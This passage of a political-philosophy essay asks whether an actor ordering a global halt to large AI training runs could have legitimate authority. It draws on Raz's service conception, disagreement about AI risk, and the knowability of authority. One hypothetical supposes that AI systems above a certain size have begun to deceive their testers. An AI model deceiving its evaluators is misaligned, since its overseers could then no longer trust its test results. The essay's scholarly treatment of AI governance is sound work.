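Even for the first year, the emergency reply may show only that the actor is permitted to intervene, like the party guest who takes a drunk driver's keys. Star and Delmas cite a similar example from Raz, who thinks that he could be justified in knocking out and locking up people with a dangerous disease, but that he would not be exercising authority over them.

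An actor can also have a right to obedience without a right to use force. A 2014 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians describes an imaginary council that everyone has a duty to obey but that may never force anyone to comply. The post also suggests that most political philosophers who write about the subject think governments may be permitted to coerce people who have no duty to obey them.

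Himma objects that nobody may enforce a rule against people unless those people have a moral obligation to follow it. He also argues that whoever punishes them must normally be someone to whom they owed that obligation. If a neighbour's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but it is usually for the parents to punish him. These claims are plausible about punishment but less so about prevention, since a person with a dangerous disease may have done nothing wrong before someone stops him from leaving the house.

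We can test whether the emergency creates a duty to obey by asking whether people would have the same duty if they had the same information but no order. Suppose the injured hikers need a particular bandage. You should apply it whether your friend tells you to or you read about it in a first-aid manual, so your duty comes mainly from the hikers' injuries. But if she tells you to hold one man still while she treats him, and you could just as usefully have fetched water, her instruction settles what you must do.

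If the halting actor publishes strong evidence that a run is dangerous, the developer should stop because of the danger, and the order adds little. The order matters more when several limits would be equally safe and developers need to follow the same one, because it can settle which limit they must respect. Himma would say that their duty still comes from one another's compliance. Even on Raz's view, that duty covers only what developers need in order to stop together, and doesn't give the actor a general right to command them.

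The difference between a permission and a right to command affects what the actor may do:

| What the actor does | Permission to prevent harm | Right to command on this matter |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a dangerous run | Enough, if the force is proportionate | Not needed |
| Stops a safe run above the limit | Enough only if the run would endanger others by weakening the halt | Enough, if the limit binds the developer |
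| Fines a developer after a run has ended | Not enough | May be enough, if it includes a right to punish |
| Orders developers to report every large run | Not enough to create a duty to report | Enough, if reporting falls within its scope |

An actor with only a permission to act can still rely on the duty not to interfere, which applies even to people its orders don't bind. But a developer that merely declines to fill in the actor's reporting forms might not be interfering.

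Engineers who believe their next run is safe and know they could hide it might still have a duty not to start it, because doing so could end a halt that protects everyone. If the actor has only a permission to act, the engineers would owe this restraint to the people they might endanger and to the developers that had stopped, but they would not owe the actor obedience.

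## Whether reasonable disagreement about AI risk defeats the claim

Some developers would reject the halt order because they think the danger is small, and some well-informed people would agree with them. On Raz's view, the order could still bind them if following it would in fact help them act on their reasons. Several philosophers reply that when competent people disagree about what there is reason to do, being correct does not by itself give anyone the right to settle the question.

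### What informed people disagree about

People who argue about AI risk may disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or whether a halt would help.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI was demanding and required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

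Others expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, denies that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can lead to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already AGI.

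Forecasts also depend on how researchers word the question. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116.

The same survey asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. It was 10% among respondents asked about the same outcome caused by people losing control of AI. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than the same catastrophe from any cause, so neither figure is very precise. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part.

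More discussion may not narrow the disagreement much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to exchange arguments for several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since the medians for very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years were closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

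Researchers are just as divided about whether slowing down would help. When AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose the halt order, perhaps because they expect it to push the work into secret military laboratories. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might accept a halt in principle but think a five-year halt starting now would be wasted.

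Suppose a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The halt would save 400 million lives on average if the worried group's estimate of 20% is right, and 2.4 million if the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right. If the halt also delayed treatments that would have saved 10 million people, the worried group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it, even though they agree about how the halt works and how much each life is worth.

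### Waldron and Christiano on fair procedures

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the phrase "the circumstances of politics" for situations in which people need to act together but disagree about what to do. Rondel uses this idea to argue against Raz that if reasonable people disagree about which decisions are best, they will also disagree about who is good at making them. A developer that puts the risk at 0.12% will see an actor's estimate of 20% as evidence of poor judgement, so the actor can't win the developer over by claiming to judge AI danger well.

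Waldron's own argument, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), is about whether judges should be able to strike down laws that violate a bill of rights. Raz, in *O desacordo na política*, a Portuguese translation of his article "Disagreement in Politics", sets out the reasoning before criticising it:

1. We give people rights because we think they can reason about moral questions and see beyond their own interests.
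2. People who can do that can also work out what rights they and others should have.
3. If they disagree, it is disrespectful to take the question away from them because it is too hard or too important.
4. They should therefore decide it together, with an equal say.

Waldron calls this equal say "the right of rights". He rejects choosing whichever procedure best protects rights, because we would first have to know what rights people have, and people disagree about that. The halting actor faces a similar difficulty. To show that it identifies dangerous runs better than developers do, it seems to need an agreed list of dangerous runs.

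Raz replies that we can often judge a procedure without knowing the right answer. For example, we can know that a judge shouldn't hear a case against her brother's company without knowing who ought to win. Similarly, people who disagree about AI risk could agree that a laboratory shouldn't set a limit just above its own next system. This reply is convincing, but it helps us more to rule out bad decision-makers than to identify good ones, since an actor with nothing to gain from a halt might still be very bad at estimating risk.

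Raz also doubts that an equal vote gives people much control over their rights. Someone who argues a case before an impartial, well-prepared court may have more influence over the result than one voter among millions. A small AI company might likewise achieve more by showing its test results to the actor's inspectors than by voting on the limit. But this supports the actor only if its inspectors listen to the company and can change the limit.

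Thomas Christiano gives a different argument for an equal say. People are fallible and tend to see the world from their own position, so someone whose judgement always gives way to another person's has reason to feel that society treats them as an inferior. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions. He thinks the same principle limits the assembly's authority, because it is also the basis of individual rights. A majority that took away a minority's right to speak, for instance, would undermine the equality that gave its decisions authority.

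In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) defends the related claim that people who disobey a democratically made law fail to respect their equality with other citizens. This claim doesn't support the authority of a laboratory that orders a halt on its own. Other citizens had no part in making that order, so a developer that defies it isn't placing itself above them, and the laboratory is more plausibly the one claiming a superior position.

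A fair procedure can also give people a reason to accept decisions they think are wrong. Rondel gives the example of citizens who have never voted for a winning party. If they always vote for the party they think would govern best, they must believe that every election has produced the wrong result, yet they can still regard the government as legitimate. A developer that had opposed every limit adopted by a treaty body might likewise regard those limits as legitimate, provided it had a fair chance to influence them.

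But fairness can't be enough, because tossing a coin to decide whether to halt AI development would be fair but absurd. Rondel accepts this and quotes David Estlund's point that voters who share a systematic error can do worse than a coin toss. A vote on training limits might be an example if most voters had learned about AI from films.

It is also unclear what these arguments imply when no fair procedure exists. No assembly represents both AI developers and everyone their systems could endanger. Waldron and Christiano might have to conclude that nobody yet has authority to order a worldwide halt, but that wouldn't make dangerous training permissible. Christiano starts from urgent tasks such as keeping people safe, and values democracy as a way for people to carry out those tasks as equals. An assembly that could never act before a catastrophe would fail at the task that gave people reason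 to create it.

### Quong on contested truths

Jonathan Quong's objection would remain even if the actor used a better procedure. Raz is a perfectionist, meaning he holds that governments may promote what is truly good for people. Quong criticises this view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). According to Billingham, Quong's three main objections are that perfectionism is manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate.

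The relevant charge here is illegitimacy. Raz's normal justification condition lets the truth about people's reasons determine who has authority over them, even if they reasonably reject that supposed truth. Quong thinks that free and equal people owe one another justifications that all reasonable citizens can accept. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, he describes liberal rights and institutions as a fair framework that people with very different beliefs can freely endorse, not as a means of promoting one way of life.

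Applied to the halt order, the objection goes as follows:

1. To meet Raz's condition, the actor relies on the claim that large training runs are very dangerous.
2. Some reasonable developers reject that claim.
3. Nobody may rule free and equal people on grounds that they can reasonably reject.
4. The actor therefore lacks authority over those developers, even if the runs really are very dangerous.

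The third premise is the weakest if it covers every kind of disagreement. Quong mainly has in mind disagreements about religion and how to live, and he allows governments to act on contested views about justice. Critics call this arbitrary. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* presents their complaint that people disagree just as reasonably about justice as about the good life. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice usually share some basic premises and draw different conclusions from them, while people who disagree about the good life may share none.

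LeCun and Hinton presumably agree that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, but they differ over how likely that is. In this respect, most disagreement about AI risk resembles disagreement about justice. Quong's view may therefore allow a legitimate government to act on a contested estimate of AI risk, as governments already do when they regulate medicines. It gives much less support to a private laboratory, which has no existing right to make decisions for the public.

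Quong also accepts that a decision can be wrong and still be legitimate. In *Can Unjust Laws Be Legitimate?*, Kardos (2026) discusses with him how to tell reasonable disagreement from laws that come from prejudice, corruption or self-interest. That distinction applies both to those who object to a halt and to those who impose one. A developer that doubts the danger because of the evidence has a stronger complaint than one that doubts it because its next model is nearly finished. A treaty body that sincerely overestimates the risk has a better claim to legitimacy than a laboratory that exaggerates it to hold back its rivals.

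The answer depends largely on who counts as reasonable. On what Quong calls an internal conception, a theory needs to justify political power only to citizens who already accept certain liberal values. Billingham replies that perfectionists could choose a different group of citizens and equally claim to justify their views to everyone reasonable. An actor could abuse this idea by counting only people who take AI risk seriously as reasonable. It could then say that every reasonable person accepted its halt, but only because it had excluded everyone who disagreed.

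### Raz's reply that disagreement leaves reasons unchanged

In "Facing Diversity" (1990), Raz criticises what he calls epistemic abstinence. Curco (2015) explains that people who practise it refrain from claiming in public debate that their own moral views are true, in order to secure agreement on shared principles. Raz thinks that John Rawls's political liberalism depends on such abstinence and that it can't succeed. According to *Public Reason as a Basis of Political Culture in Liberal Democracies*, Raz holds that a political theory needs a foundation in objective values. Anyone who recommends a principle of justice presents it as the right one, even if their reason is that it would help people live together.

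Even if the actor tried to stay out of the argument about AI risk by presenting the halt as a compromise between worried people and sceptics, it would still be claiming that people ought to accept the compromise. A sceptic who thinks there is nothing to worry about could reject that claim too.

Raz goes further in "Disagreement in Politics", where he points out that deferring to other people's beliefs would mean treating them differently from our own. If an engineer believes that a training run will kill people, her reason to stop it is the danger, not her belief in it. She can admit that if she is wrong, she has no such reason. If she lets the run go ahead just because her colleagues disagree, she gives their opinion a weight that she doesn't give her own.

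Raz also argues that a rule against ever acting on disputed principles defeats itself. People dispute that rule too, so by its own terms we shouldn't follow it. Someone could exempt the rule from itself, but would then need to explain why controversy rules out every other disputed principle and not this one. He doesn't think this refutes more modest rules. A government could sensibly avoid controversial grounds when it would lose little by doing so.

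Any decision about a large AI training run relies on a disputed claim. A government that forbids the run assumes that it is too dangerous, and one that permits it assumes that other people should bear the risk. If a developer can reasonably reject the first claim, its neighbours can reasonably reject the second. Quong could reply that commands need a special justification and permissions don't. But that requirement exists to protect people from being subject to others' decisions, and a run that might kill the neighbours subjects them to the developer's decision.

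Raz also objects to requiring only reasonable people's agreement. The decision affects unreasonable people's lives too, so it isn't obvious why their agreement shouldn't count. And reasonable people can hold unreasonable beliefs. A child taught only creationism at home and at school may be reasonable to believe it. Raz thinks that in a diverse society someone could reasonably reject every political principle now in use. So if the halt order needed the agreement of every reasonable developer, a single reasonable sceptic could prevent it.

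On Raz's view, a developer's reasons still depend on how great the danger is, not on how many experts agree with the actor. Raz's reply shows that disagreement alone doesn't defeat the actor's claim. But it can't show that the claim is true, and it raises the separate problem of how developers could know whether it is.

### Raz's reply that disagreement creates the need for authority

Raz also thinks that people often need an authority because they disagree. If a government had authority only over those who could accept it without giving up their fundamental beliefs, a committed anarchist could exempt himself from its laws. Kirby quotes Raz's remark about Nazis and religious extremists: "They are the people we need a government to control." A law against murder, for example, would be little use if it didn't apply to people who thought murder was their duty.

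If a developer could exempt itself by sincerely denying the danger, the halt order would fail to bind the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Raz's example depends largely on our certainty that the Nazi is wrong, but a well-informed sceptic about AI might be right. The need to control people who disagree would also support a government that thought the halt was the greater danger. That government could forbid anyone to interfere with AI companies and describe the halting actor as an extremist it had to control.

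Raz's example also gives better support for a permission to stop dangerous people than for a right to command them. To establish that a developer had a duty to obey, Raz would still need to show that the actor's directives helped the developer act on its own reasons.

### Restraint by an actor that may be right

Raz thinks an authority should not ignore people who disagree with it, because respecting people as rational means respecting their ability to revise their beliefs. This requires free speech, explanations of policy and openness to contrary arguments. He also favors restraint because strong opposition can make a policy backfire, and because a government that alienates its opponents may help worse people into power. Another reason is that disagreement is evidence that someone has made a mistake, so each side should check whether it has.

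How much weight an authority should give disagreement as evidence depends on who disagrees. Raz gives less weight to disagreement that comes from ignorance or prejudice, and more when a government rejects the best expert advice or decides for communities whose lives it doesn't understand. Since the sceptics about AI risk include leading researchers, an actor that dismissed them without examining its own estimate of the risk would show poor judgement.

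An actor that takes the sceptics seriously may still have reason to order a halt. Suppose it starts at 20% and gives equal weight to a sceptic's 0.12%. A simple average is about 10%. A geometric average of the odds, which gives more influence to very low estimates, is about 1.7%. In the earlier example, a halt that cut a 1.7% risk by a quarter would save about 34 million lives on average, more than the 10 million that would be lost because of it. But if the halt had only a one-in-four chance of working, it would save about 8.5 million, and the actor shouldn't order it. Disagreement about whether a halt would help could therefore matter more than disagreement about the danger.

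Raz also thinks that authorities should avoid forcing people to act against their consciences. The halt order mostly forbids actions rather than requiring them, which makes such conflicts less common, but they could still occur. An engineer who believes that a larger system would save patients might feel complicit in their deaths, and one who thinks the halt is wrong might hate having to disable her own company's chips. Raz suggests that, where possible, a state should pay willing people to provide a service instead of imposing a duty and exempting objectors. The actor could do this by hiring volunteers to enforce the halt.

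Raz also holds that existing political settlements deserve some respect. Many arrangements may be acceptable in principle, and the one a country has adopted can bind its people even if another would have been just as good. If a country already had a working system for licensing large training runs, the actor would need to show that the system left people in serious danger, not just that the actor would have designed it differently.

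### A shared reason to have the question settled

People who disagree about AI risk may still agree that leaving the disagreement unresolved is bad for everyone. Companies can't plan if they expect a ban every few months, and governments that fear one another's AI projects might sabotage them.

Suppose a worried developer and a sceptical one disagree about whether to halt AI development. Each scores 4 if someone else settles the question in their favour and 2 if it is settled against them. If nobody settles it, each scores 2.5, because they face half-kept pauses and occasional sabotage. An arbiter equally likely to rule either way gives both an average of 3, so both have reason to accept one. The halting actor is certain to order a halt, which gives the worried developer 4 but the sceptic only 2, so the sceptic would do better with the 2.5 from leaving the question open.

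A shared reason to have the dispute over AI risk settled supports only an arbiter who might decide against a halt. Two neighbours who disagree about their boundary both have reason to accept a surveyor's ruling, but that reason does not extend to a surveyor who promised the land to one of them before measuring it. An actor that halts AI development could claim to be an arbiter only if it was willing to change its mind.

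Some sceptics might not want an arbiter. A developer who thinks that a race is harmless and a ruling would only bring delays might score an open dispute at 3.5 and arbitration at 3. On Raz's view, the correct scores depend on the developer's real reasons, so the developer might be wrong. But an actor that says so is again relying on its own contested estimate. It also can't create the shared reason by threatening to destroy chips and then offering its ruling as a way to avoid the destruction.

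The actor might reply that people would disagree about the arbiter too, and that only the actor has the power to enforce a ruling. That power matters for coordination, but having it doesn't mean the actor should also make the ruling. A bailiff enforces a court's decisions without deciding the cases. An actor that could disable chips anywhere might agree to let an independent body decide what limit to set, if any, and then enforce that decision.

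That body would need to answer both factual questions and questions of value. Cosker-Rowland and Simpson (2021), in *Epistemic Permissivism and Reasonable Pluralism*, observe that it seems arbitrary to hold a factual belief while thinking that the opposite belief would be just as reasonable on the same evidence. Political commitments don't seem arbitrary in this way. When experts disagree about whether a system would escape its builders' control, more evidence may show who is wrong, so a panel of technical experts who gain nothing from either answer could reasonably be asked to estimate the risk. Waldron's and Christiano's arguments are much stronger on how many delayed treatments a given reduction in the risk is worth, because that is a question of value, and Hershovitz says experts have no special claim on such questions.

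The actor may have a limited claim to authority while the arbiter is deciding. Courts sometimes order a property developer not to demolish a building until they have decided whether the law protects it, because demolition can't be undone and a few weeks' delay usually does no permanent harm. Even a sceptic could find a similarly brief halt to AI training reasonable, if someone other than the actor set its end date and the arbiter could rule that training may resume.

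## Whether an authority must be knowable to those it binds

On Raz's view, disagreement about AI risk doesn't change a developer's reasons, but it can leave the developer unable to tell whom to follow. Raz accepts in his 2006 article that this matters, so an actor might judge AI danger perfectly and still have no authority over developers because they couldn't find out how good its judgement was.

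### Raz's argument

The argument, which Kirby quotes at length, has five steps:

1. The point of being under an authority is that it gives people a way to conform better to reason.
2. They do this by following its directives.
3. Except in special circumstances, they can follow an authority reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what it has directed.
4. If they can't have such beliefs, it is a matter of luck whether they follow the right body.
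5. A body whose legitimacy its subjects can't know therefore can't do what authorities are for, and so has no authority. In Raz's words, "to exist authorities must be knowable".

Suppose ten research groups each order developers to follow their verdicts on training runs. One group is right 90% of the time and the others half the time, but nobody can tell which group is the reliable one. A developer that picks a group at random and obeys it will be right 54% of the time. If the developer is right 70% of the time on its own, it does better to ignore all ten, even though obeying the reliable group would make it right 90% of the time.

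The last step is the most doubtful. Someone could say that the best group has authority but developers have an excellent excuse for ignoring it. On that view, developers would breach a duty without deserving blame, whereas Raz thinks they have no such duty. His view fits the idea that authority is a service, since nobody can use a service they can't find, but the argument doesn't rule out the alternative.

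For Raz, something is knowable if an inquiry suited to its importance would reveal it. In his example, you would gain £5 by finding someone willing to give you £10 for £5, but it would be silly to spend a week knocking on doors to find them. If more is at stake, a longer inquiry is reasonable. A laboratory about to start a huge training run can't call the actor's legitimacy unknowable just because three engineers would need a month to check the evidence.

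Placani explains that a subject's reason to investigate an authority depends on how much better the subject would conform to reason by following it. A university group that could never afford a large training run has little to gain from following the limit, so it has little reason to investigate the actor, however terrible an AI catastrophe would be.

This rule is hard for a sceptic to apply, because a developer that thinks the danger is tiny will also think a brief inquiry is enough. On Raz's view, how long the developer should look depends on how great the danger really is, which the developer doesn't yet know. It can deal with this by inquiring in stages, as someone who notices a faint smell of gas checks the cooker first and calls an engineer only if the smell persists.

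The inquiry can also be informal. Kirby notes that Raz lets people rely on what others tell them, and on their own reflections about events, even if they can't fully explain their conclusions. A small company could therefore learn from engineers it trusted at other companies that the actor was reliable.

### Being able to know and actually believing

Kirby finds two requirements in Raz's argument. Subjects must believe that the authority meets Raz's other conditions, at least in the sense that they would agree if asked, and they must be able to confirm this by a suitable inquiry.

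A developer that throws away the actor's evidence unread may be able to know that the actor has authority and still not believe it. If authority required actual belief, the developer could avoid being bound by the halt order by staying ignorant. It is more plausible to require only that the developer could find out.

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, calls a fact accessible to you if you could realistically follow some procedure that would lead you to know it. He doesn't know the capital of the Gambia, but it is accessible to him because he could easily look it up. Quantum mechanics is not accessible to him, given his training and abilities, even though he can imagine a world in which he understood it.

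This weaker requirement doesn't quite fit Raz's third step, because a developer that could know about a good authority but doesn't is no more likely to follow it than one that couldn't know. Raz's defender can reply that an authority only has to give people a way to do better. A medicine's label gives a patient a way to take the right dose even if he refuses to read it.

### Kirby's dilemma

Kirby argues that Raz has to choose between self-reliance and perfectionist government, both of which he wants. Self-reliance is the idea behind his reply to Wolff that people who accept an authority still act on their own judgement. A perfectionist government may act on truths about the good that some of its citizens reject.

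If authority requires subjects to believe that it meets the service conception's conditions, their self-reliance is protected, but a government loses its authority over everyone who sincerely rejects its view of the good. If authority doesn't require that belief, a perfectionist government can bind people who reject its view, but they have to submit to a body that, by their own judgement, has no claim on them. In "Government by Consent", Raz imagines a government telling citizens to follow its laws "whether or not you agree with them".

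Kirby argues that Raz can't escape the objection by requiring only that people could come to know, because long inquiry into questions such as abortion and religion has only entrenched disagreement. If inquiry did bring everyone to agree, governments could appeal to that agreement and wouldn't need Raz's theory.

Raz also says that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand any justified principle. Kirby disputes this using the rival political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. If Nozick's theory were true, and Rawls studied it carefully and still rejected it, it would be odd to say that Rawls could in principle have accepted it. Rawls might have accepted it if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby's dog might also have accepted it if it had been a libertarian philosopher, so Kirby thinks this sense of "could" is too loose.

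A defender of Raz has a better reply in the case of the halt order, because developers mainly need to know whom to rely on. You can find out that a bridge inspector is good at her job without being able to inspect a bridge. Developers could check how well the actor had judged earlier systems, even if they disagreed with it about the next one. Such a check would help less with judging how large the danger is, since weeks of argument between worried forecasters and sceptics hardly changed either group's estimates.

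The actor's claim to solve a race between developers may be easier to check. A developer can see that its rivals have let inspectors into their data centres and stopped their largest training runs. The developer still has to know that a joint halt is worthwhile, which depends partly on the danger, but it doesn't have to know that the actor is wiser than its own engineers.

Some careful sceptics would remain unconvinced. Kirby considers a reading on which Raz could accept this, because a government may sometimes coerce people over whom it has no authority. He says the drawback is that the government couldn't punish those people for breaking the law, because the law never bound them. This is a serious problem for a criminal justice system, but a less serious one for the halting actor. If it stopped a sceptical developer's dangerous run and didn't fine the developer afterwards, it would still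 achieve most of what the halt was for.

### Acting as if the actor were legitimate

Placani doubts that meeting the normal justification condition gives subjects a reason to believe that an authority is legitimate. She relies on a distinction, which Raz also uses, between believing something and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act on the assumption that it is true because you think there is good reason to do so. In an example she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes a very tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until he has checked, because so much depends on it. People can also accept a claim they don't believe, as when scientists base their research on a theory they don't think is true.

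Placani argues that the normal justification condition supports only acceptance. If a developer would do better by treating the actor's directives as binding, it has a reason to act as if the actor were legitimate. But the knowability condition requires a reliable belief that the actor is legitimate. She adds that a false belief in the actor's legitimacy could explain or excuse the developer's obedience but couldn't justify it.

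A defender of Raz could answer that the claim "this developer would do better by following the actor" is true or false, and that evidence for it is a reason to believe it. If Raz is right that meeting his conditions makes an authority legitimate, the same evidence is a reason to believe that the actor is legitimate. Someone who learned that the actor meets those conditions would then need no further evidence of its legitimacy.

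This answer assumes that Raz's conditions are complete, but he admits that they aren't always sufficient. A developer might know that a laboratory met both the normal justification and independence conditions but not know that it had secretly sabotaged a treaty to make itself indispensable. Placani's gap between acceptance and belief would then exist, because the developer would have good reason to follow the laboratory's limit for now but not yet have good reason to believe that the laboratory had a right to set it.

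### Whether "right reason" is too vague

Raz often says that a legitimate authority helps people conform to "right reason", but Placani complains that Raz never fully explains what this is. People with different values and traditions would test an authority against different standards. Pre-emption might make the test harder, because subjects who set aside the reasons behind a directive may be unable to tell whether it was correct. Rabanos (2022), in *Autoridad, condición de justificación normal y test de legitimidad*, also questions whether there is a sure way to verify that an authority meets the normal justification condition.

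Placani rejects the reply that subjects don't need to know what right reason is, only that the authority is better placed to follow it. She argues that subjects should be able to criticise an authority that fails to deliver what it promised, and that they need some test of success to do that.

She is right that they need a test, but it doesn't require a complete theory of reason. Patients can tell that a surgeon is bad if her patients die much more often than those of other surgeons with similar cases, even if they can't define health. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for an AI system to kill thousands of people. Pre-emption also leaves developers free to test the actor by studying its past decisions.

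Vagueness matters more when the result is close. In the original comparison of mistakes, following the actor was better if a missed danger was more than 12 times as bad as a needless stop. If "a missed danger" means thousands of deaths and "a needless stop" means a late product, people with very different values will agree that the actor meets the condition. They may disagree if the stop delays a medical treatment and a missed danger has to be more than 132 times as bad. Developers might therefore be unable to know that an actor meets the condition when it only just does.

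### Secret evidence and secret capabilities

Brinkmann describes a conscript called Anthony who looks hard for evidence that his country's war is just and finds none. The war is just, but only a few politicians and diplomats know why, and they keep the reasons secret. It seems troubling to force him to fight.

A developer could be in Anthony's position. A coalition of states might learn from a spy that systems above a certain size have begun to deceive their testers, and order a halt without revealing why. If the developer can't discover this evidence or find another good reason to think the coalition is reliable, Raz's condition implies that the evidence gives the coalition no authority over the developer, even though the coalition is right.

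Brinkmann denies that legitimacy always has to be knowable. One of his arguments is that injustice can make a government illegitimate and can also be hidden. In his example, subtle discrimination drives a talented student of colour out of an elite college, and everyone, perhaps including the student, concludes that he lacked ability. Raz could accept that an illegitimate actor can hide its faults, because he requires only that real authorities be knowable. But if a laboratory that wanted to cripple its rivals could look exactly like an honest one, a developer's belief in the honest one wouldn't be reliable.

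The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Brinkmann mostly uses "legitimacy" to mean at least a permission to use force. The coalition might be permitted to stop a run for reasons it can't reveal, while the developer has no duty to obey it.

The coalition doesn't always have to publish its evidence to gain authority. If independent experts whom the developer has good reason to trust could examine the evidence and report on it, the developer could know that the coalition was reliable without seeing the evidence.

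Publishing the evidence creates a different problem for an actor that claims to know better. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) examines Raz's reply to Darwall's example of a financial expert who directs him how to save for retirement. Raz says that Darwall must be able to know that the expert knows better. But once Darwall believes her about which fund to choose, she no longer knows better than he does on that question, so she doesn't meet the normal justification condition for it.

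The halting actor might therefore lack authority while its evidence is secret, and lose its advantage once developers have read and believed that evidence. Raz's reply also oddly implies that a patient who believes a regulator's warning about a drug would not be subject to the regulator's authority over that drug, while a patient who ignores the warning might be. Both should still avoid the drug, so the result matters little to their health, but it fits badly with Raz's claim that expertise justifies a regulator's authority.

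According to McBride, Raz thinks authority does better where people need to coordinate, or where someone has to draw a precise line that the existing reasons leave vague. The halt order both coordinates people and draws such a line, so publishing the evidence would not weaken that part of the actor's claim.

Secret capabilities are less useful to the actor than secret evidence. An actor with an undisclosed way of finding 95% of hidden runs could catch many cheaters, but developers who thought it found only half would still expect their rivals to cheat. The actor could give developers more confidence in one another by finding a few test runs they had hidden for the purpose, without revealing how it found them.

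### Which developers have to be able to know

On Raz's account, an actor can have authority over some people and not others, so the simplest answer is that the order binds only developers that can know the actor has authority over them. A leading laboratory may be able to check the actor's technical evidence directly, and a company of 20 people could rely on experts it trusts. If a government blocks the evidence and imprisons anyone who contacts the inspectors, a developer in that country may be unable to find out, and then the order wouldn't bind it even though it bound the other two.

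Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that there is a deep tension between making authority depend on what each subject is in a position to know and claiming that it gives subjects exclusionary reasons to obey. For example, a developer under a halt order has to keep asking whether its evidence still supports following the actor, but also has to avoid acting on its own view of each run. It can do both by reviewing the actor's record at set times, such as once a year, and deferring otherwise. But evidence that the actor was biased might arrive the week after a review, and the developer would be foolish to ignore it for a year.

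Coordination gives the actor a further reason to inform everyone. In the earlier assurance game, each of ten developers should halt only if there was at least an even chance that all nine others would. Suppose eight of those nine know about the actor's authority and are each 99% likely to comply, while the ninth can't know and is 60% likely to comply. The chance that all nine comply is then about 55%, so halting is still the better choice. If the ninth is only 50% likely to comply, the chance falls to about 46%, so the informed developers should no longer halt, and the actor can lose its authority over them because one other developer doesn't know about it.

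### Authority that begins later

An actor that lacks authority when it issues an order can gain it later. Suppose the coalition orders a halt in January and publishes its evidence in June, and a careful developer would need two months to check that evidence. Until June, the developer can't know that the coalition is a better judge, so the order doesn't bind the developer on that ground. By August, the developer can know, and if the coalition meets the other conditions, the developer has to comply for the rest of the halt.

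Whether a developer is bound in June and July depends on what knowability requires. If it is enough that an inquiry would reveal the coalition's authority, the duty begins in June, although a developer that is still checking has a good excuse for not recognising it. If authority requires actual belief, the duty begins in August at the earliest. A developer that started a forbidden run in July would therefore have breached the duty only on the first reading.

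Neither view makes the duty retrospective. A plain-clothes police officer who shows her badge halfway through an argument can expect people to obey her from then on, but she can't complain that they didn't do so earlier. Likewise, if the developer carried out a large run in March, the coalition couldn't publish its evidence later and then fine the developer for having disobeyed. The run might still have been wrong because it endangered people, and a court with its own authority might be able to punish the developer for that.

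Developers can also lose this knowledge. If the evidence turned out to be forged, or if the inspectors who had vouched for it left and nobody could check their successors, developers might no longer have good grounds for following the coalition. Its authority would then lapse, even if its judgement was as good as before.

### Inquiry in an emergency

An emergency raises the stakes, which justifies a longer inquiry, but it also leaves less time for one. A developer may be able to assign 50 engineers to the question instead of two, but it can't do three months' work by tomorrow.

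The developer can often stop while it investigates. Suppose the actor warns that a run will produce a system that could kill a million people, and after a day's checking, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the warning is true. Continuing would lead to 50,000 deaths on average. If pausing for a month would lead to 1,000 deaths by delaying medical research, the developer should pause. It doesn't have to know that the actor has authority, because a 5% chance that the warning is true is reason enough. This doesn't give the actor authority over the next five years, since the developer can use the month to find out whether it should keep following the order.

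The relevant facts are easier to know in some emergencies. Bystanders at an accident can see within seconds that someone has taken charge and that the others are following her. Developers could likewise learn quickly that their rivals had stopped, but they would need much longer to learn that the actor judged AI danger better than they did.

An actor also can't use an emergency to excuse its secrecy if it had time to prepare. If it knew for a year that it might have to order a halt, it could have let developers examine its methods during that year. If it waited until the last day, it might still be permitted to stop a dangerous run, but it would be to blame if developers couldn't know that they ought to obey.

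## What evidence could show in advance that the actor qualifies

Because Raz thinks authorities must be knowable, a halting actor needs evidence that developers could check before the five years begin. On Kirby's reading, developers would have to form a justified belief about each of Raz's other conditions, so a general impression that the actor is competent would not be enough. For the halt order, the evidence would have to support four claims:

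| What the actor must show | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It judges AI danger better than developers do | Its sealed predictions about new systems are more accurate than theirs | It keeps revising its estimates and won't explain why |
| It will keep to its stated aim | It obeys its own limit, and outsiders can inspect its accounts and instructions | It owns a business that the halt would protect |
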